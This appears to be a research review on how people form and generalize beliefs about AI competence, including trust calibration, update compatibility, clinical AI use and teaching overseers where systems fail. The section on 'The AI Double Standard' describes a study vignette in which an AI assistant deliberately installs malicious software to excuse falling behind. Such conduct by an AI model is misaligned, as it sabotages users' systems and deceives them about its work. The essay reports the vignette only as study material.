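Participants who never saw the scores expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions out of 12 on average, and another person to beat them by 0.8. Feedback removed most of this difference, but after 16 sets participants still rated the better AI partners about 0.6 questions higher than equally accurate human partners, and the worse ones about 0.2 higher.

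The researchers then tested whether people judge a partner by a single ability, as the ability model assumes, or by a separate ability for each topic. They fitted both versions to the early estimates and used them to predict the later ones. For AI partners, the single-ability version typically assigned a probability of about 16% to the estimate a participant actually made, and the four-ability version assigned about 18%. Random guessing among the 13 possible scores would assign 8%. People therefore noticed differences between topics, but allowing for these differences improved the predictions only a little.

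People's estimates of the four abilities were much more closely correlated for AI partners than for human ones, even among people who had seen the real scores. This can mislead people. At first, they overestimated the weaker AI partners overall but underestimated them in mathematics and video games. After one round of feedback, they lowered their estimates by similar amounts in all four topics, including the two where the AI had done better than they expected. In the last round, their estimates for the different topics were still too close together, so they had not fully learned where the AI was strong.

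It made some sense for participants to be cautious and keep their estimates near the partner's overall average, because they had seen only three scores for each topic before the last round. The comparison with human partners is more telling, because participants had the same amount of evidence about them but varied their estimates more from topic to topic.

The study is evidence about what people believe, not about how AI systems work. The AI partner combined different models, chosen for each topic to make it resemble a person. Participants who expected its abilities to be correlated across topics might have been more accurate about a single real system.

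People also based their expectations of AI less on their own performance than they did their expectations of other people. Participants who saw no scores and thought they had done badly on a set lowered their estimate of another person's score, but hardly changed their estimate of the AI's. This fits the school mathematics experiment, in which how hard a problem was for humans affected people's expectations of ChatGPT less than their expectations of another person.

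The carry-over that Biswas and colleagues found is consistent with a belief that abilities are linked, although their study had no human partners for comparison. Dreyfuss and Raux found this belief to be stronger for "Morgan" than for the "black box", so it may depend partly on how human the system seems.

A general impression can also be too low. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people who saw a system's weaknesses first went on to underestimate it. A manager who first tried the assistant on its worst task might be slow to try it on its best one.

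### From one system to another

People also carry judgments over to systems they have never seen work. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 people, mostly about government services. In one, participants read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32 after a faulty recalculation. Half read that an algorithm had made the mistake, and half that a person had. They then rated from 1 to 7 how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky.

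The average rating was 5.32 for the other algorithm and 4.84 for the other person. Longoni and colleagues found similar gaps in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology. In another experiment, scores on a 16-question test of knowledge about AI made no detectable difference.

Longoni and colleagues argue that people generalize more between algorithms than between people because they think algorithms are more alike. In the classic floridium experiment, people likewise needed fewer examples to generalize about a category they thought was uniform. Participants rated the similarity of algorithms doing this sort of work at 5.60 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.46 for people doing it. Differences in these ratings statistically accounted for about 70% of the gap in expected failures. However, participants rated similarity after predicting the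 failure, so some may have been justifying their predictions.

A stronger test varied how similar the algorithms seemed. Some of the 403 participants read that different contractors train each state's algorithms, and that the algorithms therefore have very little in common. They rated the second algorithm's chance of failure at 4.64 on average, compared with 5.28 among people who had not read this. The average rating for a second person was about 4.4 either way. The description was close to an instruction not to generalize, but a general dislike of algorithms would not have disappeared so easily.

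In another experiment, the gap disappeared when the second algorithm would help a person make the final decision. Participants may have assumed that the person would catch the algorithm's mistakes, which is a simpler explanation than weaker generalization.

Every participant in these experiments read about a failure, so the results can't show how much reading about it changed their expectations. Participants might have expected more errors from the second algorithm anyway. In some of the experiments, Longoni and colleagues reduced this problem by telling everyone that, on average, 35% to 40% of benefit calculations are wrong.

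Generalizing between systems can also be reasonable. As Seymour and colleagues note, companies train a small number of large language models, then adapt and rebrand them for many apps. If the firm's second AI product runs on the same model as the assistant, the assistant's failures are good evidence about that product. Even separate models can share weaknesses, as they did on Humanity's First Exam. Generalizing is less reasonable for government algorithms, which are unlikely to be much alike because, as Longoni and colleagues point out, agencies build them separately or buy them from different contractors.

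*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect but explains it differently. In its four experiments, people generalized AI errors to other AI systems more broadly than they generalized human errors to other people. The paper attributes this to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. That belief would explain why people expect one system to repeat an error. To expect the error from other systems, they would also have to think those systems share the flaw, so perceived similarity may still be part of the explanation.

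*One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) studied people's use of algorithms rather than their predictions about them. According to Biswas and colleagues, it found that after people worked with several algorithms, one algorithm's poor performance made them less willing to use unrelated ones. If so, a bad experience with the office assistant could keep staff from using a good transcription program. *Transferable XAI* (2026), which tested ways of helping people apply an explanation of one AI system to another, also found that users generalized too far between systems.

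### When the AI behaves badly

In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) tested whether people generalize from one AI system's misconduct. Participants read about an office assistant that did calculations and summarized information. In one version it followed standard procedure, and in the other it deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind. The first experiment had 720 participants and described the assistant as either a chatbot or a human personal assistant. The second had 684 and named the assistant Ezal. The table shows participants' ratings, from 1 to 7, of how likely a whole group was to act immorally.

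| Group | After a neutral act | After a harmful act |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human personal assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

One bad chatbot and one bad human personal assistant damaged their groups' reputations to a similar extent, with no statistically significant difference. A clear difference appeared only with the widest categories, where Ezal's misconduct changed opinions of AIs but not of humans. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see humans as varied and AIs as much the same, although the study did not measure this.

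The result could also be explained by how much experience people have with each group. Everyone has met thousands of people, so under the Bayesian benchmark, one more case should hardly affect their judgment of humans. They have much less experience with AIs, so one case should matter more even if the two groups seemed equally varied. Calling the result a double standard is also a little misleading, because participants still thought AIs less likely than humans to act immorally after reading about the harmful AI.

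The experiment measured moral judgments, and people may generalize differently about competence. A person who sabotages a colleague's work might still be excellent at arithmetic. The finding that uniformity matters therefore rests mainly on the experiments by Longoni and colleagues. None of the experiments on error and misconduct shows whether one system's successes make people trust another. Seymour and colleagues studied 20 students who had used other conversational AI and were trying Microsoft's Copilot for the first time. The students relied on what they already believed about language models and web search. With so few students and no comparison group, the study shows only that people sometimes carry beliefs over to a new system.

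### When a system changes

An update can make an overseer's past experience with a product misleading, even though the product's name stays the same. The students who tried Copilot commonly believed that it would give the same answer to a question later as long as its sources had not changed. They did not seem to consider that the model itself could change.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will have to return to hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it with elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor may make worse decisions with the new version despite its higher accuracy.

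The researchers tested this with their assembly-line game, in which players learn when to trust Marvin. Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% for some players. When the update introduced no new errors, players' results improved. When it moved the errors to different objects, players did worse than those whose Marvin stayed at 80%, because they had to learn its weaknesses again.

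Bansal and colleagues measure how far an update preserves old successes with a compatibility score:

compatibility = share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right.

The game's payments show why compatibility can matter more than accuracy. Players earn 4 cents for accepting a correct judgment, lose 16 for accepting a wrong one, and get nothing for overriding. A player who knew exactly where the old Marvin failed would average 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents a round. The table shows what that player would earn after the update if they kept overriding Marvin in the same cases.

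| Where the new version fails | Compatibility | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| Only where the old version failed | 1.00 | 3.2 cents |
| Anywhere, regardless of the old errors | 0.85 | 0.8 cents |
| Only where the old version succeeded | 0.81 | 0.2 cents |

A newcomer who knew nothing about Marvin and accepted everything from the new version would average 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent a round. In two of the three cases, an experienced player who kept to the old rule would do worse than that newcomer. In the real game, players saw the result of every round and could correct their mistakes. An overseer who checks only the tasks where the old version failed would discover such mistakes much more slowly.

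Ordinary retraining doesn't guarantee compatibility. The researchers trained simple programs to predict reoffending, loan defaults or deaths in hospital, first on 200 cases and then on 5,000. The extra data improved every program, but the compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76. Penalizing new errors during training raised compatibility, at first with little loss of accuracy.

Those programs are now old and were tiny by current standards. *MUSCLE* (2024) applies the same idea to language models, with a strategy for keeping new versions compatible with earlier ones. How people adjust when a language model changes is less well studied, so the best evidence on how people adjust to a changed system still comes from a game about defective boxes.

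The manager can estimate compatibility directly by keeping a random selection of requests that the assistant handled correctly and rerunning them after each update. If the new version gets all 20 of 20 such requests right, its compatibility on work of that kind is probably above 0.86, because a less compatible version would pass all 20 less than 5% of the time. The manager also needs to rerun the requests that the old version got wrong, since the update may have fixed them.

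## Field studies of users and professionals

Most participants in the experiments described so far judged an AI system they would never use again. Studies of real products and working professionals can show whether the same inferences change what people do later, though it is often harder to tell what caused the change.

### Strange errors from a parenting chatbot

Dreyfuss and Raux followed their mathematics experiments with one on Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey stores questions with answers that the site's staff have checked. It scores how similar the text of a user's question is to the stored questions, and displays the answer to the best match if the score is high enough. When it makes a mistake, it therefore usually gives a sound answer to a different question.

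Some of these errors are easier to understand than others. One user asked which car seat was best and got advice on where in the car to install one, while another asked the same question and got advice on choosing a brand of baby food. Neither learned which seat to buy, but a person might conceivably mistake the question for one about installation, but hardly for one about baby food.

The researchers searched about 2,200 real conversations for pairs like this one, where two users asked the same question and both got a useless answer. Parents rated each answer's usefulness, and others estimated the chance that a reasonable person would misunderstand the question in the same way. In the five pairs the researchers chose, the two answers had the same median usefulness, but one error was more understandable. Even the more understandable errors had median estimates of only 13% to 25%, compared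 with 0.5% to 12% for the stranger ones.

The researchers then recruited 905 people who were parents, expecting a child or trying to conceive. Everyone saw the same three useful answers, followed by two useless ones. The useless answers were understandable errors for 451 people and strange ones for the other 454. Participants then chose between a link to Dewey and a link to a list of parenting articles. Over the next three weeks, the researchers checked whether participants' internet addresses appeared in Dewey's records.

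| | Understandable errors | Strange errors |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the link to the chatbot | 49% | 39% |
| Used the chatbot within three weeks | 3.3% | 1.3% |

After the first error, the group that saw strange errors also estimated Dewey's accuracy about 14 percentage points lower than the other group did. The difference in later use is less certain, because it amounts to about 15 people against 6 (p = 0.045). Since everyone saw two errors, the experiment can't show how many people would have chosen the chatbot if they had seen none.

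### How similarity takes the place of difficulty

In the mathematics experiments, people treated failure on an easy problem as stronger evidence of low ability than failure on a hard one. With Dewey, the similarity between the answer given and the answer wanted replaces difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux define an answer's reasonableness as how similar people judge it to be to the closest useful answer. Their version of the ability model assumes that better advisers tend to make more reasonable mistakes.

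Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of a good adviser's misunderstandings are strange, compared with 50% of a bad adviser's. Knowing only that an adviser has misunderstood a question, a parent thinks the adviser is equally likely to be good or bad. If the misunderstanding is strange, the probability that the adviser is good falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 17%. If it is understandable, the probability rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) = 64%.

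This is a sensible way to judge a person, but applying it to Dewey requires human projection, this time by assuming that Dewey's measure of similarity between texts matches a person's. Dewey always displays the closest match by its own measure, which here was the baby food answer.

### Whether the parents were mistaken

Dewey is accurate overall, and raters found a large majority of its answers very useful, so people who gave up on it because of two strange errors may have missed a good source of advice. But strange errors may still be informative. The participants didn't know how accurate Dewey was, and a chatbot that matches car seats with baby food might well be bad at matching questions in general. Because this experiment covered only one chatbot, researchers would have to compare many to find out whether the ones that make stranger errors also make more errors.

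Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call the inference a mistake. Most users know very little about how an AI system works, so it may be rational for them to start from what they know about people. Someone who judged each kind of task separately would avoid false assumptions but might learn more slowly.

Strangeness may not explain the whole difference between the groups, because the strange answer also had a slightly lower average usefulness rating in all five pairs (about 1.8 against 2.1 out of 5 overall). This is probably a minor problem, since none of these rating differences was statistically significant and the researchers adjusted for usefulness in their analysis.

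The more serious one is that people may not notice an understandable error, just as they accepted wrong labels on ambiguous sentences about laptops and jackets. One user asked whether it was safe to eat chicken salad during pregnancy, and Dewey replied that salad is a healthy choice. A hurried reader could take that as an answer. Another user got a reply about chicken liver, which nobody would mistake for an answer. The researchers told participants to read carefully, but some may still have counted understandable errors as successes. The errors that most reduce trust therefore aren't necessarily the most harmful, since people may act on errors they don't notice.

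### Consultants using GPT-4 in 2023

The best-known field experiment on jaggedness is now mainly of historical interest. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The study came out as a working paper in September 2023 and in *Organization Science* in March 2026, according to the Digital Data Design Institute's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026).

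In a study of 758 consultants, some worked without AI and others had GPT-4, then the leading model. About half of the consultants did 18 tasks that the researchers expected GPT-4 to handle well, such as proposing a new shoe and planning how to market it. On average, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more of these tasks, worked 25% faster, and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher in quality.

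The other consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The researchers designed this problem to be beyond GPT-4 by making the right answer depend on interview details that changed the meaning of the figures. About 84% of the consultants without AI solved it. The success rate among those with GPT-4 was 19 percentage points lower on average.

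Different consultants did the marketing and the business analysis, so the experiment doesn't show that they saw GPT-4 do well at the first and wrongly inferred that it could do the second. Those who got the brand problem wrong may have relied on GPT-4 because of something they had seen before the experiment, or because its answer was persuasive. The researchers also used only one problem beyond the model's competence, and chose it for that reason, so the 19 points don't measure how much harm GPT-4 did in ordinary consulting.

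GPT-4 is several generations out of date, so its weaknesses in 2023 are a poor guide to those of current models. But the experiment is still good evidence that skilled professionals can do worse with an AI system than without one, even in their own field.

### Radiologists who misjudged the AI's evidence

Professionals can also fail to benefit from a system that is better than most of them. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists diagnose past patients from chest X-rays. They hired some through radiology companies and recruited the others through a hospital group in Vietnam. For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions and decided whether to recommend treatment or further tests.

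The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history and whether they saw an AI system's predictions. The system gave a probability for each condition based on the X-ray alone. To judge accuracy, the researchers compared each estimate with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The specialists could be wrong about a patient, but the results were similar when the researchers defined the standard in other ways.

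The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%, but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did improve their accuracy.

Gains in some cases and losses in others roughly canceled out in the average. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. They also did better with it when they had been unsure, and worse when they had been confident that the condition was absent.

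To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula for how radiologists combine their own view with the AI's:

log odds with AI = *b* × evidence from the AI + *d* × log odds without AI.

The odds are the probability that the patient has the condition divided by the probability that the patient doesn't. The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of how many times more likely its prediction is for a patient with the condition than for one without it. Someone who combined the two correctly would have weights *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and would count only the evidence that the AI adds to what they already know. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own view.

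Giving the AI too little weight can't by itself explain why the AI sometimes made radiologists perform worse, since even a small adjustment in the right direction is an improvement. The best-fitting version of the formula also has radiologists mistakenly treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own, even though both came from the same X-ray.

Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and puts the probability at 40%, while the AI puts it at 30%. The AI's figure looks like evidence for the condition because it implies odds almost four times those of the average patient. A radiologist who treated it as new evidence and used the estimated weights would raise the estimate from 40% to 50%. But the AI was probably responding to the same shadow, so its lower figure may be a reason to lower the estimate.

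The fit is good, but the researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis. The weights also describe the group as a whole, and 48% of the radiologists did improve with the AI.

The radiologists had far more information than the office manager has. Before starting, they read about the AI's accuracy on different conditions and how it compared with other radiologists, and they looked at the X-rays and the AI's output for 50 example patients. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate. Evidently, people can think well of a system and still not know how much weight its answer deserves in a particular case. All the radiologists got the same introduction, so the study can't show whether the 50 examples helped.

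Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, with few going to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. This conclusion depends on the mistakes radiologists make when combining the evidence. If they combined it correctly, it would be best to show them the AI's prediction in many more cases.

### How much checking people choose

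The radiologists reviewed every case, whereas the manager has to decide which work needs reviewing. Recent studies of that decision mostly rely on self-reports. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 63 people, 40 of them researchers, briefly tried an AI system for reviewing scientific literature. When asked how much they trusted its summaries without further human checking, 22 gave a high rating, 22 a neutral one and 19 a low one. The researchers' ratings did not differ reliably from the others'. People evidently had very different opinions after a short trial, but their ratings don't show whether they would actually stop checking the summaries.

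A single early failure can lead some people to stop using an AI tool. One of the 22 participants in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) got a wrong verdict from an AI fact-checking tool and didn't use it again that session. The tool was right on 44 of 45 verdicts in one comparison, so this person probably gave up a useful aid. Most participants were less drastic, and 13 let the AI make a first assessment but kept the final decision.

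Regular users of language models also seem to adjust to a model's errors rather than give up on it. Most participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) said that false statements from a model had changed how they worked with it but had not caused a general loss of trust. They checked answers more strictly at work than in everyday use, and some relied on intuition when they couldn't check an answer elsewhere.

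How much people check an AI system's work also depends on things other than its record. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites earlier findings that people rely on AI more when checking it takes more effort, and that software developers' trust depends partly on what their peers tell them about their own experiences. A manager who can't read Portuguese might therefore check a system's Portuguese translations less than its calculations, even if she has less reason to trust the translations.

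Anthropic has studied how people use Claude Code, its coding agent. At the time of the study, users had to approve each action by default. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, new users turned off this requirement in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used the agent at least 750 times. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes this as a move from approving every step to intervening when something seems unusual.

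Growing trust is only one possible reason. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, notes that some users may have changed the default to suit their preferences. People who had bad experiences may also have left long before their 750th session. Approving an action doesn't always mean checking it, since users approve 97% of the requests they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

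### What people had seen before

Field data seldom include the examples that formed a user's opinion. About 60% of the radiologists had already worked with AI tools, and that experience may have affected how much weight they gave this one. The Claude Code figures show that people changed how they supervised the agent, but not which success or failure led them to change.

Dreyfuss and Raux faced this problem with Dewey's records, which covered about 16,000 users. People whose questions closely matched Dewey's stored ones tended to come back more often, as one would expect if good answers build trust. But the records did not show who the users were or whether they had used Dewey before. Parents with common questions might get better matches and also have other reasons to return. Dreyfuss and Raux therefore ran an experiment in which they chose the errors and asked participants for a new estimate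 after each answer.

A workplace study could combine the two approaches by recording which outputs a professional checked, whether they noticed any errors, and which later outputs they accepted without checking. If the researchers also randomized which outputs professionals were asked to check in the first week, they could tell whether an early failure on a routine email made them check translations more often a month later.

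## Trials of ways to choose and present better examples

An assistant that fails 63% of calculations would still get three in a row right about 5% of the time, so the manager's three correct calculations don't rule out that failure rate. Overseers can judge competence better by collecting more examples, and researchers have also tested whether people learn more when someone selects or explains the examples for them.

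### How much a run of successes can show

If a system fails a proportion *p* of tasks, its chance of passing *n* independent tasks in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians count a failure rate as compatible with such a run, at 95% confidence, if a system with that rate would produce the run at least 5% of the time. The highest compatible rate is therefore

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Trials without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
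|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed for the 5% bound from 59 to 93.

These figures are upper limits, not estimates. A system that passes ten trials may well fail only 1% of the time, and someone who knows that it runs on a leading model has good reason to expect a rate that low. The limits assume that the manager picks tasks at random from the work the assistant will do, the results are independent, someone recognizes every failure, and the system doesn't change. Three calculations are not a random sample of office work, so the 63% limit applies only to calculations.

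### What near-duplicates are worth

Overseers often test a system on several versions of one request, such as four invoices from the same supplier. The results are not independent, because a system that fails one version is more likely to fail the others. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*.

Here *m* is the number of versions and *r* is their intraclass correlation, which measures how much they succeed or fail together. Dividing *m* by the design effect gives the number of independent tests the versions are equivalent to.

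For the 12 best models on Humanity's First Exam, *r* was between 0.09 and 0.20. Four close variants therefore have a design effect of 1.27 to 1.60, which makes them worth 2.5 to 3.1 independent tests. That is probably more than most people would guess. Under the similarity-coverage model, for instance, a third calculation hardly strengthens the case that the assistant can do office work. But each further variant of the same request adds less, and however many the manager tries, they are never worth more than 1/*r* independent tests, which is 11 if *r* is 0.09 and 5 if it is 0.20.

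The design effect describes the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide to runs without a failure. The scores Kelly and colleagues published allow a more direct calculation. Gemini 4 Carbon passed all four attempts on 93.8% of prompts, and did so on all four prompts in 80.5% of families. If the prompts in a family had been independent, the second figure would have been 77.4%. A family without a failure was therefore equivalent to about 3.4 independent prompts without one. The same calculation gives 3.0 to 3.6 for the other leading models.

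Repeating the same request adds little with the best model but is more useful with less consistent ones. Averaged across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in whole-family scores came from prompts that a model failed on some attempts and passed on others.

Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that had made at least one model fail, so the correlation may differ in ordinary work. It would be higher in an office where the assistant was excellent at some jobs and poor at others. If *r* were 0.5, four variants would be worth only 1.6 tests. The formula also assumes that the requests behind the variants are a random sample of the work. Four different tasks are at least as informative as four variants of one task, so variants are useful mainly because they are easy to produce.

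### Teaching with selected examples

Random tests give a good estimate of how often a system fails, but the manager also needs to know where it fails. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) tried to teach this with nine well-chosen examples.

They assumed that people apply the lesson of an example to any new case that seems similar enough, and otherwise act as they did before. Their program picks examples one at a time, each with a range of cases it should apply to, choosing whichever would most reduce such a person's errors. If people never extend a lesson too far, this method provably achieves at least 63% of the greatest improvement possible with the same number of examples.

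The researchers tested the method on crowdworkers who answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. They simulated an AI that was always right on some of 11 topics, such as soccer or music, and always wrong on the others. For each teaching example, participants answered a question and then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer. They also saw two contrasting examples that marked the boundary of the topic, and wrote themselves a rule. They then chose whether to answer each of 15 new questions themselves or let the AI answer, without seeing its answer first.

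The 50 people who had these lessons scored 58.2 out of 100 for how closely the words of their final answers matched the correct ones. Another 50 people, who had no lessons but could see the AI's answer before deciding, scored 57.6. The lessons seem to have helped people recognize questions they should answer themselves, since they scored 67.6 on those questions, against 57.6 in the other group. But when they let the AI answer, they scored 50.7, against 57.8. The comparison is probably unfair to the lessons, because only the other group could reject an AI answer that looked wrong.

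Only half of the taught group wrote down the right lessons. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad ("AI is good at people", when the lesson was about musicians), too narrow, or about the type of question rather than the topic. The remaining 11 wrote something irrelevant. Those who wrote the right lessons scored 62.8, against 53.5 for the rest of the group, but they may simply have been more careful people.

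An example alone doesn't show how broadly its lesson applies. A correct answer about a singer could mean the AI is good at music, at questions about people, or at questions whose answer is a name. The contrasting examples may have reduced this ambiguity. In a third group, which saw examples chosen by another method and no contrasting ones, only 14 of 50 people wrote the right lessons.

### Putting the lesson into words

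If half of the learners draw the wrong lesson from an example, a teacher can state the lesson for them. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated this in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. Their program finds groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little, and a language model describes each group. The program then searches for counterexamples and has the model revise the description. In one example, the model changed "highways at night" to "uncongested highways at night" after the program compared the group's pictures with one of a busy city street.

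The researchers tested the resulting lessons on two tasks, with about 50 people in each group. In the first, participants used an image-recognition system to help them look for traffic lights in blurred photographs. In the second, they used GPT-3.5 to help them answer multiple-choice questions from a standard benchmark.

| Condition | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
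| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI and a recommendation on each case, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons raised accuracy on the traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points (adjusted p = 0.042), but it is less clear that the written rules caused the gain. People who practiced on examples from another method, with feedback but no descriptions, got 80.4% right, and the difference between the two kinds of lesson could easily be due to chance.

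The lessons had no effect on the multiple-choice questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 was so much better than the participants that they had little to gain from overruling it. Its explanations also often included expressions of uncertainty, which may have given people much of the same information as the lessons. People who saw only a recommendation to use or ignore the AI did worse than those who saw none, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

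### Warnings beside each case

People may also forget a lesson, or not notice when it applies. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) avoided both problems in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* by displaying a warning next to each case it applied to. A typical warning gave the model's accuracy as 20% for that type of case. The 225 participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, classified satellite images or identified birds. Some worked without AI, some with a simulated AI, and some with the AI and the warnings. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases but 3 of 10 cases from two groups on which it performed poorly.

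People with the AI and the warnings were roughly 14 points more accurate than people without AI at judging reviews, and roughly 8 points more accurate at identifying birds. There was no significant difference on satellite images, where people got about 90% right on their own. But adding the warnings to the AI did not reliably improve overall accuracy in any of the three tasks. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

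A warning is useful when people can catch the AI's mistake themselves. The AI often confused two kinds of woodpecker, and people who saw its answers without a warning did worse on these birds than people without AI. The warning prevented this because people could tell the birds apart once they knew to look.

Warnings about the reviews didn't help in the same way. The AI was right on only 20% of reviews with more than three exclamation marks, and the warnings made no significant difference to participants' accuracy on these reviews. Since every review was either genuine or fake, participants could have been right 80% of the time by reversing the AI's answer. They apparently needed to be told what to do, not just how accurate the AI was. Similarly, a manager who can't read Portuguese would gain more from being advised to send contracts to a translator than from learning that the assistant gets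 60% of them right.

Cabrera and colleagues also think the warnings made people rely more on the AI in cases that had no warning. The evidence for this is weak. If it is true, an incomplete set of warnings could do harm, because overseers may treat every case without a warning as safe.

### Why lessons about language models are harder

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues investigated why lessons had failed to help people working with GPT-3.5. A lesson is worth teaching only if it describes a kind of task that the system often fails and that accounts for a good share of its errors.

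They looked for such patterns in 4,900 school mathematics problems, sorted by the skill each one requires, and counted a skill as a weakness if the model got at least a third of that skill's problems wrong. GPT-3.5 had five weaknesses, not counting one skill on which accuracy was zero, and these five accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a better model, had only one, which accounted for 11.2%. Someone who learned that weakness perfectly would still be unprepared for almost nine tenths of GPT-4o's errors.

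Both models are now old, but the problem may well be worse with current ones. Leading models' failures on Humanity's First Exam were mostly isolated prompts, so a lesson would have few patterns to describe. The main exception is visual perception, where a short rule such as "Check anything the assistant had to read from a picture" would cover many failures but also send a lot of correct work for checking.

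Programs also describe weaknesses imprecisely. Stringham and colleagues had a language model rate how well automatic descriptions matched known weaknesses, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). The method Mozannar and colleagues used in 2023 never averaged more than 3.25. Giving another language model all the errors and asking what they had in common usually scored higher, averaging up to 4.47. Some of the lessons in the earlier trial may therefore have been partly wrong.

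Stringham and colleagues also argue that the earlier trial was wrong to measure people's accuracy. Someone may know that GPT-3.5 is unreliable on a question and still be unable to answer it, so their accuracy won't improve even though the lesson succeeded. The office manager is often in this position, and could send a difficult letter to a professional translator. Stringham and colleagues instead asked people whether they would use the AI for each question.

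Twenty people judged 20 questions, learned the descriptions from the earlier trial, and then judged the same questions again. Eighteen people improved, and the average improvement was large. But results varied widely between subject areas, and in some areas people got much worse.

| Subject | Correct judgments before | Correct judgments after |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
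| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

In the subjects where people got worse, they seem to have applied descriptions to questions that the descriptions didn't fit. People still have to judge whether a new task is similar enough to match a description, so written lessons don't remove the need to generalize.

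The overall improvement is also uncertain. No comparison group judged the questions twice without lessons, so practice may explain part of it. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The researchers recruited them after most of the crowdworkers in a pilot had misunderstood the task or not taken it seriously.

### Capability profiles

Researchers use capability profiles to try to predict a system's success on new kinds of task, which a list of weaknesses doesn't cover. They rate each task by how much it demands of several abilities, estimate how much of each ability the system has, and compare the two. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares this to predicting a high jumper's next jump, for which knowing that the athlete can clear two meters is more useful than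 knowing that the athlete has cleared 85% of all bars so far.

The method builds on *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), by Zhou and colleagues, which introduced 18 scales for rating what a task demands. *Scales++* (2025) describes how GPT-4o rates each test question from 0 to 5 on scales such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and knowledge of natural science. Zhou and colleagues used such ratings to build a program that predicts whether a system will answer a question correctly. They report that it predicts well on unseen questions, including those from new benchmarks. This is good evidence that the ratings contain useful information, but a program made the predictions, not people reading a profile.

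Prunty and colleagues rated about 19,500 benchmark questions on their own set of abilities, which they merged into eight groups, and profiled six AI systems. For each ability that a question requires, they subtract the demand from the system's capability to get a margin. They then combine the margins into one number, *z*:

*z* = *α* − ln(average of e^(−margin)).

The constant *α* is the same for every question. The ability model's logistic curve then gives the chance of success, with *z* in place of ability minus difficulty. A system now has several abilities, and the formula gives the most weight to the one with the smallest margin.

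Suppose a task requires language and planning, and the assistant has a margin of 3 in language and −1 in planning. If strength in one fully made up for weakness in the other, the average margin of 1 would give a 73% chance of success. The formula gives 42% when *α* is 0, because poor planning can spoil a well-written plan. An overseer impressed by fluent writing could easily make the more optimistic prediction.

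The six systems had similar profiles. They were strongest in factual memory, language and social understanding, and weakest in reasoning about objects and actions. All six are now outdated, and the questions were mostly text, so the profiles don't describe current AI agents that use tools.

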